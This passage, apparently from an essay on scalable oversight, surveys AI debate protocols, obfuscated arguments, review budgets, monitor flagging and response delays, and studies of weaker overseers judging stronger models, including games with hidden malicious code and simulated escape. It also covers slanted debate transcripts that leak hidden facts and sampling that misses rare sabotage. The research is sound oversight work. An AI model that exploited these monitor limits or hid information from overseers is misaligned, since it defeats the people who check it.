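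Suppose the last claim is a $240 dinner, which A included in its total. A person reads the receipt and the policy and decides whether the company should pay. If the answer is no, A loses. If A's total was right, an honest A can give the correct running total every time, so B can only lead the debate to a claim that A handled correctly, and B loses.

Nobody has to look at the other 999,999 claims. An honest prover can win even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, because no amount of computing makes a wrong total add up. The theorem shows that honesty is a winning strategy, but not that training two real models to win debates will make them honest.

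### What the debate costs

The theorem limits the provers' computing time, the verifier's time and the number of questions the human judge must answer. In the table, *T* is the number of steps in the original computation, *S* is the memory it uses, and *l* is the length of a question to the judge. The formulas leave out constant factors.

| Cost | Debate by halving | Debate with cross-examination |
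|---|---|---|
| Each honest prover's time | *T* log *T* | *T* log *T* |
| Verifier's time | *S* log *T* | *l* log *T* |
| Questions to people | constant | constant |

In the new version of AI debate, an honest prover does little more work than the task itself requires, whereas the original 2018 proposal let provers compute without limit. The new version is "doubly efficient" because it also keeps the verifier's work manageable.

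In a debate by halving, the verifier reads one description of the computation's state per round. For the expense claims, that is only a running total and a position in the list, but for a program with a large memory it could be very long. Cross-examination avoids this by having A write out every step and B point to one it considers wrong. The verifier then reads only that step and whatever it depends on. The verifier can also question separate copies of a prover, which makes it harder for a dishonest prover to give consistent answers.

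The number of questions put to a human stays constant because the models narrow down the dispute themselves, and only the final step may need a person. A billion claims would take 30 rounds instead of 20 and would still end with one question.

The judge can also have little to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts the bits that the judge inspects. For a computation of a million logic gates, 23 bits are enough: 20 to identify the gate that debater B disputes, and three for that gate's output and two inputs. This result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and it counts bits instead of human judgments, which may take much longer than reading a bit.

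### When people disagree

A constant number of questions can still be very large. Real people give different answers to the same question, so Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras also designed a debate for uncertain judgments. In their example, a model reviews studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. It leaves out one study because it estimates a 75% chance that a person would find a clear methodological flaw in it. If B objects, the verifier asks human raters. A wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%.

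"Close enough" has to be very close, because small errors in many such estimates could add up to a wrong conclusion. The protocol as published asks for about

$$192\,(150K)^2\ln 100\approx 2\times10^7K^2$$

human answers about the disputed step. *K* measures how sensitive the conclusion is to human judgment. If *K* is 1, shifting the probabilities of all the human answers by up to one percentage point shifts the probability of the final answer by at most one point. Even then, the formula gives 20 million answers. A tighter proof could probably reduce this a great deal, but nobody could run the debate with these constants. For very sensitive tasks, *K* can grow with the number of steps, and the debate may then save nothing.

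Sensitivity also matters when the answers are clear. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, describe a claim that is true if most of the published papers on a subject support it. Suppose A says that 66 of 99 papers support the claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 really do, so A must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Checking ten of the 66 at random would then expose at least one error 96% of the time. But if A says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single error could reverse the conclusion, and B would have to check all 50. In their protocol, B can win by showing that A's argument is too sensitive to small errors.

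Another objection to debate, raised in *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026), is that it assumes two equally able models, one of which is truthful. The paper's protocols need only one prover. One kind works for results that would stay the same even if a small share of the human judgments were wrong. If errors in up to 1% of the judgments can't change a result, a false result requires errors in more than 1%, and 300 random checks have a 95% chance of finding one. The prover must also show the verifier that it asked the human judges the right questions.

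People can also misapply a check, so the guarantees in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) depend partly on how often that happens. If a person misjudges 5% of expense claims, a debate that ends with one question can go wrong 5% of the time. Asking five people and taking the majority answer lowers this to about 0.1% if their mistakes are independent. But B chooses which claim the debate ends on, so a dishonest B could choose one that most people misjudge, and asking more people would not help.

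### Reasoning that a person could have judged

The theorem requires that the models be able to write out their reasoning in a form that careful human analysis, however lengthy, could have judged correct. In the formal model, this written record is a series of steps, each of which is either mechanical or a question for human judgment, and its length grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. A person with enough time could read the whole record, answer every question and reach the same verdict as the debate.

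This is the formal counterpart of sped-up human work. The AI may do in an hour what would take a person a century, but a person could assess each step. The debate saves the judge from having to read everything, without giving the judge any new understanding.

The steps have to be reasons for the answer, though, not just operations of the machine. As Bostrom and Aaronson pointed out, a person could in principle replay an AI's computation by hand. A debate about that arithmetic could establish that a neural network's output was "yes", but not that "yes" was the right answer. An AI that thinks much as people do but leaves no readable record of its reasoning would also fail the condition.

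In one respect, the condition covers more than sped-up human work, because it concerns checking a solution, not finding one. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras include the case in which a model finds its own solution and argues for it. The theorem applies if experts could follow that argument step by step, even if no expert would have found the solution in a thousand years. A gain can therefore be qualitative relative to human experts and still be open to human checking.

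The guarantee does not cover arguments whose flaw nobody can find. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) addresses this problem with a different protocol.

### More actions than anyone can afford to check

*Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (Shlegeris, 2024) argues that the more central problem is an AI whose individual actions people could understand given enough time, but which takes far too many actions for people to study each one that closely. Discussions of scalable oversight often imagine instead an AI whose actions people could never understand. In the situation Shlegeris describes, the aim is to get better oversight for each hour of human work. A researcher who co-wrote the debate theorem agreed in a comment, and described his paper as covering "the purest quantitative situation for debate".

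Shlegeris accepts that some actions could be so subtle that checking just one would cost more than the whole AI project. For those actions, it makes no practical difference whether checking is impossible or just too expensive. But he expects much of the risk to come from early powerful models that aren't much smarter than people. He finds it implausible that a dangerous action by such a model would escape a review that used the project's entire budget, but very plausible that it would escape the review the project could afford for each action.

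Bowman, Hyun and colleagues created this kind of shortage artificially in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). Participants had five minutes to answer each question about a 5,000-word story that would normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read. They could chat with an AI assistant that often made mistakes. On this task and a set of specialised exam questions, people with the assistant scored about 10 points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they did without it. The results count only four people per task, and on the reading task they exclude a fifth participant who scored 89% without help, compared with 49% for the others.

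Suppose that AI agents make 10,000 changes a day to a company's software and an engineer needs 30 minutes to review each one properly. Reviewing them all would take 5,000 hours a day, or 625 engineers working eight hours each. The company has 20 reviewers, who each cost $100 an hour, so its daily budget is 160 hours, or $16,000. The table shows how much review that budget would buy with cheaper methods.

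| Method | Human time per check | Hours needed per day | Share the budget covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full review of every change | 30 minutes | 5,000 | 3.2% |
| AI-assisted review of every change | 3 minutes | 500 | 32% |
| One debate question about every change | 1 minute | 167 | 96% |
| One debate question about the 10% of changes that B disputes | 1 minute | 17 | 100% |

Under the debate theorem, the human effort needed to check an action doesn't grow with the action's length. The theorem doesn't limit the number of actions, so even one short question about every change slightly exceeds the budget. The last row fits the budget only because the company trusts B to object when something is wrong. After training, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras would go further, using no human judgment and trusting A's answer unless B points out a flaw.

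The time per check may also rise. According to *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (2026), AI-generated changes drew 1.39 times as many review comments as human-written ones, and 1.92 times as many discussions that the programmer had to resolve before submitting. If review time rose in proportion to comments, a 30-minute review would take about 42 minutes. The AI-generated changes that passed review were less likely to need reversing later, so the extra effort may have been worthwhile.

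Checking a random sample takes less work than checking every change, but it is much better at detecting common flaws than rare ones. If 1% of the changes have a serious flaw, reviewing 320 of them at random gives a 96% chance of finding at least one. If an agent has sabotaged a single change, the same review has only a 3.2% chance of including it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes a form of sampling in which researchers have to explain AI-written work to independent auditors. If a quarter of all projects would fail such an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of catching at least one. The number of audits needed doesn't grow with the number of projects, so sampling can still reveal widespread failures as output grows, but it can't be relied on to stop a rare harmful action.

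Bodkin and colleagues agree with Shlegeris that the main difficulty is volume. They warn that the amount of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before experts become unable to understand it. Figures that Pistillo and colleagues collected from Anthropic suggest how large the volume already is. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at the company at any one time. Automated monitors on its most-used internal platform flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people reviewed about 50 of those after further automated filtering. The monitors flagged one or two in every thousand transcripts, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million a week.

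If each transcript took half an hour to review, it would take 1,250 full-time staff to review all the flagged ones and at least 625,000 to review every transcript. A large company could afford to review the flagged transcripts if it considered the problem important enough, but it could not afford to review them all.

### Throughput and delay

Shlegeris distinguishes two ways oversight can be too slow. *Throughput* is the number of checks that reviewers complete in a given time. *Delay* is the time between an action and the verdict on it.

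More AI workers take more actions, so more actions need review each day. A company can keep up by hiring, because different people can review different actions at the same time. If it has too few reviewers, reviews are delayed. The 20 reviewers in the example can fully review 320 changes a day. If the company sends them 400 a day, the backlog grows by 80 a day. After 20 working days it reaches 1,600 changes, and a new change waits five days for review.

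Faster AI workers also produce more actions, and each minute of delay holds up more of their work. Suppose an agent works for an hour, then waits half an hour for a person to approve the result before continuing, so it is idle a third of the time. If the agent becomes ten times as fast, it works for six minutes and still waits 30, which leaves it idle 83% of the time. Each cycle takes 36 minutes instead of 90, so the agent is only 2.5 times as productive. Hiring more reviewers would not help much, because a single review is hard to divide among several people. This is another instance of Amdahl's law, with human review as the sequential part.

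Pistillo and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic that Claude spends around 80% of session time waiting for human input. Making the model 2.5 times as fast would shorten such a session by only 12%.

A company can avoid the wait by letting agents continue while a review is pending, but then a harmful agent can continue too. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but stopping the run took another two and a half hours. Over the whole period, an agent ten times as fast as a person could do about 28 hours of human work. Anthropic says its human reviews almost always take place within a week. That may be soon enough to notice a pattern of bad behaviour, but it is too late to prevent most individual actions.

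Debate could reduce the delay as well as the cost. B can do its own calculation while A works, and the two models can finish 20 rounds much faster than a person could read the full record. If a person is free to start on the final question immediately and needs one minute to answer it, the fast agent in the example would spend about 14% of its time waiting instead of 83%.

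## Where checking fails when people cannot judge the steps

A debate saves work by narrowing a disagreement to one short question, but this only helps if someone can answer that question. In the expense-claim example, a person only had to decide whether the company should pay for a $240 dinner. Suppose two chess programs disagree about a plan and trace the disagreement to a single position, which one rates as winning for White. A grandmaster studies the position and can't see why. The programs could list the moves that might follow, but with about 30 legal moves per turn, the next ten moves by each side allow about 3.5 × 10²⁹ continuations. The rating condenses what the program learned from millions of games, and there may be no short list of simpler questions that could replace it.

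*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes the general problem that an argument may be short in a form an AI can judge, but too long for even the AI to write in a form a person could judge. If the length of the human version grows as the cube of the AI version's, an argument of 10,000 steps becomes one of a trillion. The debate theorem in the previous section does not help here because it requires the AI to write out the whole human version.

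Human experts have the same difficulty with laypeople. Barnes and Christiano argued in *Debate update* (2020) that experts can be justifiably confident of many things that they could not prove to a layperson in a reasonable time. Their concepts make their arguments much shorter, and they may trust those concepts because of experience rather than any argument. For example, a radiologist may recognise a tumour after seeing thousands of scans, and a patient can't check that judgment step by step.

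### Flaws that neither side can find

An *obfuscated argument* is a long argument that both debaters know is wrong, though neither can find the mistake. The standard example uses a 617-digit number, the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors.

Debater A falsely claims that the number is prime, which means that nothing between 1 and its square root divides it. To defend the claim, A splits this range in half and says that neither half contains a factor. Debater B knows that one of them does but not which, so B has to guess. After about 1,024 rounds, only one candidate is left. The chance that B guessed right every time is about 1 in 10³⁰⁸. If B guessed wrong even once, A's last claim is true, anyone with a computer can confirm it, and A wins the debate.

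Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would defeat a real debate, because B could argue that the proof behind the quick test is much easier to check than A's claim. They found more troublesome cases when people debated physics questions about icebergs, trains and a ball on a string. A dishonest debater makes a series of claims, each of which would support the wrong answer and has about a 50% chance of being true even if that answer is wrong. After ten claims, about five will be false, and five false premises are enough to defend almost anything. Each claim also has to sound like one an honest debater would make.

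Honest arguments about the same questions were also long and fragile. Some had about 30 steps with less than half the argument written out. If an argument needs all 30 steps to be right and each has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, it has a 26% chance of containing an error. A judge who samples a few steps will usually find nothing wrong in either the honest or the dishonest argument. These examples come from a small team, so they show that people can build obfuscated arguments, but not how often AI systems would.

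Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough for a search to find any flaw, or robust enough that a few flaws would not overturn it.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* builds on the second possibility. One model, the prover, divides its claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true, without having to find the false one. The prover then picks a subclaim, says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and divides that subclaim in turn. In the last round, a person's judgment settles who was right. If the prover named the right direction, it gains the size of the estimator's error. Otherwise, it loses the same amount.

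Suppose exactly one of ten subclaims is false and neither model knows which. In an ordinary debate, the opponent would have a one-in-ten chance of picking the false one, and a one-in-a-million chance of doing so six rounds in a row. In a debate between a prover and an estimator, the estimator gives every subclaim a probability of 90%. If the prover picks one at random and says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, for an average of zero. It can gain on average only if it knows more than the estimator about which subclaim is false.

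In the earlier rounds, the estimator's latest probabilities replace the person's answer, so the estimator loses points if it contradicts itself. The prover also gets a reward at the start for giving an answer to which the estimator assigns a high probability. A prover therefore earns almost nothing for defending an answer that both models can identify as wrong.

An honest prover can be sure of winning only if its argument is *stable*, meaning that small errors in its subclaims rarely change the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, where ρ measures how fragile the argument is. In the earlier example of a claim that 66 of 99 papers support, ρ is about 4, so a 1% chance of error in each paper means at most about a 4% chance that the majority changes. For a proof with 20 steps that must all be right,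 ρ is 20.

If an argument is unstable, the estimator can defeat it by casting a little doubt on every subclaim. The protocol therefore rejects some correct arguments, probably including mathematical proofs, though an honest estimator can still beat incorrect ones. To address this, the paper suggests that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and debate the rest.

The prover must also be able to answer every subclaim in its own argument, and a person must be able to answer the questions at the end. Prover-estimator debate therefore deals with flaws that are hard to locate but doesn't give people concepts they lack. If the chess programs end with a position the grandmaster can't judge, better rules for choosing the position won't help.

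The computation the estimator needs includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. The guarantee against dishonest provers also holds only on average over many questions. The July 2026 version corrects an error in an earlier version of the main theorem by changing the definition of stability.

In October 2026, Li and colleagues removed some of these limits with the protocol that lets a debater win by showing that the opponent's argument is too sensitive. It handles the same class of problems, but its guarantee holds for each question, and honesty is the best strategy whatever the opponent does. For an argument with 99 subclaims per round, five rounds and a ρ of 4, a full search would cover about 9.5 billion questions, while an honest opponent catches a false claim in at least one debate out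 of 1,024.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better on these problems if it uses only people's answers. Further progress would need assumptions about how people reach those answers. Most of this theory analyses the game between the debaters, not how models learn from it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) shows that in some cases the best way to learn from a judge is not an adversarial debate.

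### A correct verdict with a slanted transcript

A debate that reaches the right verdict can still influence the judge in other ways. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater could win honestly while choosing evidence that hints at neglected maintenance as the cause, even though nobody asked it to settle the cause.

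They measure the effect in the debate protocol for uncertain human judgments, where a model reports a probability at each step. The model adds a tiny amount to every probability if some hidden fact is true and subtracts the same amount if it is false. When *K*, the sensitivity of the conclusion to human judgment, is 1, shifts of up to about 0.04 percentage points hardly affect who wins. The information the shifts convey grows with the number of steps and with the square of the shift. With shifts of that size, revealing most of a hidden yes-or-no fact would take very roughly six million steps, so the problem mainly concerns very long debates.

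As a partial remedy, the opponent may also object to a consistent bias over many recent steps. Averaging over about 256 steps would catch a shift of 0.04 points, but the verifier would have to examine all 256 steps instead of one. The remedy works only against a bias in one direction. Holland and colleagues measure how much a transcript reveals, not whether it misleads anyone. A judge who lacks the concepts to interpret the evidence would probably depend more on how a debater presents it.

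### Unfamiliar work that is easy to check

How an AI produced a result and how people can check it are separate matters. The table gives an example of each combination.

| | Cheap to check | Costly to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar reasoning** | A delivery route shorter than 500 km | A summary of 5,000 witness statements |
| **Unfamiliar reasoning** | A machine-checked proof that uses a strange new construction | A fishing policy whose effects appear after ten years |

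Anyone can check the route by adding up the distances. The witness statements are also easy to understand, but checking whether the summary left out something important means reading all 5,000. Specialists may need weeks to understand the main idea of a proof like that of the Unique Games Conjecture, but Lean can confirm every step mechanically.

A proof checker is also hard to cheat. *Odds Law* (2026) points out that a checker's false acceptances depend on whether its rules are sound, no matter how the proof was chosen. A trained model that grades answers often lacks this protection. If such a grader accepts one bad answer in 10,000, an AI that tries 30,000 bad answers has a 95% chance of finding one that passes.

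A proof checker such as Lean confirms that a stated theorem follows from its assumptions, but not that it is the theorem people wanted. Suppose a company wants a program that sorts lists and asks for a proof that the output is always in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and Lean would accept the proof. To rule this out, the company also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

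People still have to read the statement, its definitions and any added assumptions. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem takes about a line, while the shorter of Anthropic's two proofs takes 1.9 million. The classification of finite simple groups is harder to state because the definitions have to cover 18 infinite families and 26 exceptional groups. If an AI states a theorem using concepts it invented, the definitions may be as hard to read as the proof.

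Suppose an AI recommends closing certain fishing waters in a pattern that marine biologists can't explain. A proof could show that fish stocks recover in a mathematical model of the sea, but not that the model is accurate. If stocks do recover after ten years, the cause could be the policy or colder water. The biologists could try the policy in a few areas first, or ask the AI for predictions that they can test within a year. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) similarly suggests that overseeing much more capable systems may require evidence, tests or smaller tasks that people can assess. Early predictions are only indirect evidence, though, since a policy can improve next year's catch and still damage the stock over ten years.

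People can therefore rely on an unfamiliar method if they have a dependable test of its result. Even familiar work can be hard to keep track of if there is too much of it. Oversight is hardest when the method is unfamiliar and there is no dependable test of its result, unless people can learn to judge the method itself.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

The best direct evidence on whether experts can learn unfamiliar concepts comes from chess. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero's neural network for concepts that human players might lack (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*). They compared the line of play AlphaZero chose in a position with lines it had considered and rejected, and treated any pattern of internal activity that was stronger throughout the chosen line as a candidate concept.

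The researchers then kept only the concepts that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They also removed the 27.1% of the remaining concepts that were not easier to reconstruct from AlphaZero's games than from human games.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each studied three or four concepts. They solved four puzzles per concept, then saw AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

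| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further, to provoke a pawn move, and then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakened the black king enough for a later queen sacrifice to work. Provoking a weakness is an old idea, but a queen sacrifice for long-term gain is rare. This grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on the concept before seeing the solutions and two of four afterwards.

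The study is small. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If the teaching had no effect, at least eight of the ten changes would be rises about 5% of the time. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but the numbers of rises and falls imply a standard error of at least about 0.3. The study also had no comparison group that solved both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's solutions. The researchers acknowledge that the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for strange moves.

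Even if the gain is real, the study can't show what share of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because it filtered for teachable concepts. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, give some reason to expect people to have difficulty. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers of a grandmaster-level network, but with only 50–65% accuracy in its deeper layers. The deeper layers may use unfamiliar concepts, or store familiar ones in a form that is harder to detect.

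Finding a good move also differs from overseeing someone else's. An overseer has to notice when a strange plan is bad, but the grandmasters saw only plans that AlphaZero rated best. A closer test would mix in plausible but faulty plans and ask the grandmasters to reject them. Chess suits such lessons because a strong program can correct a student within seconds. People could not learn to judge ten-year fishing policies that way, because they would have to wait years to see the results.

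### How accuracy changes as the gap grows

Other experiments measure how well a weaker overseer judges a stronger model. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models check one another's answers on 12 benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Checkers rejected a smaller share of wrong answers when a stronger model had written them, probably because its mistakes were more convincing. Stronger models may fail mainly on harder problems, but this is unlikely to explain the result, because the rate at which checkers rejected wrong answers showed no consistent relationship with difficulty. When a strong model wrote the answers, even GPT-4o was sometimes hardly more useful as a checker than a 7-billion-parameter model.

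*Hard2Verify* (2025) seems more encouraging, but it shows only that models checked their own work better than automatic approval would have. Three leading models judged the individual steps of their own solutions to difficult mathematics problems, and their verdicts were right more often than the steps were. If a model had approved every step, its verdicts would have been right exactly as often as its steps.

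A critic can help a weak judge under some conditions. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model proposed an answer, a copy of that model acted as critic by agreeing or disagreeing, and a weaker model judged. The table compares this set-up with one without the critic. The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

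| Strong model and judge | Task | Problems each solves alone | Change in judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Visual puzzles | 61%, 29% | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Visual puzzles | 63%, 13% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 74%, 65% | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 68%, 59% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65%, 52% | −0.2 |

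Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the two pairs without a gain, judges tended to summarise the objections instead. The gap in problem-solving ability between critic and judge doesn't explain the pattern, since two pairs with almost the same gap had very different results. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. The critics were also free to say what they thought was true, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a stronger model tries to deceive its judge.

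Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied that case in four games. In one, a model hid a malicious function in a program and another model looked for it. The researchers fitted lines relating skill at each game to general ability, then estimated how often oversight would succeed against a model rated 400 Elo points higher. They allowed for a chain of overseers, each checking a slightly stronger model, and chose the length that worked best, given that every check in the chain has to succeed.

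| Game | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden identities | 13.5% |
| Hidden malicious code | 10.0% |
| Simulated escape from a company | 9.4% |

Success fell further at larger gaps. Success rates aren't directly comparable across the games, because a judge who guesses between two debaters is right half the time. Stronger models did not always deceive better. They won more often at hiding malicious code because more of their code worked, but the working code was no harder to detect. Real attacks could be subtler, since these attacks had to fit in one short program.

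Experiments with people are rarer. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people to judge claims about little-known technologies. About half began with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while questioning a single model that defended one answer made no significant difference. Each question had two possible answers, so people who read a debate scored less than 8 points above guessing. The percentages are consistent with 53 correct answers from 92 people, which is too few to rule out guessing. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy more, from 45.8% to 65.3%.

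All of these experiments used questions with known answers, because researchers needed those answers to score the overseers. The experiments therefore measure how well people and weaker models oversee a stronger one on problems that someone can already judge. For concepts that no person has, researchers would need another source of right answers, such as a proof checker or the result of a game, and neither is available for a policy that takes ten years to work.
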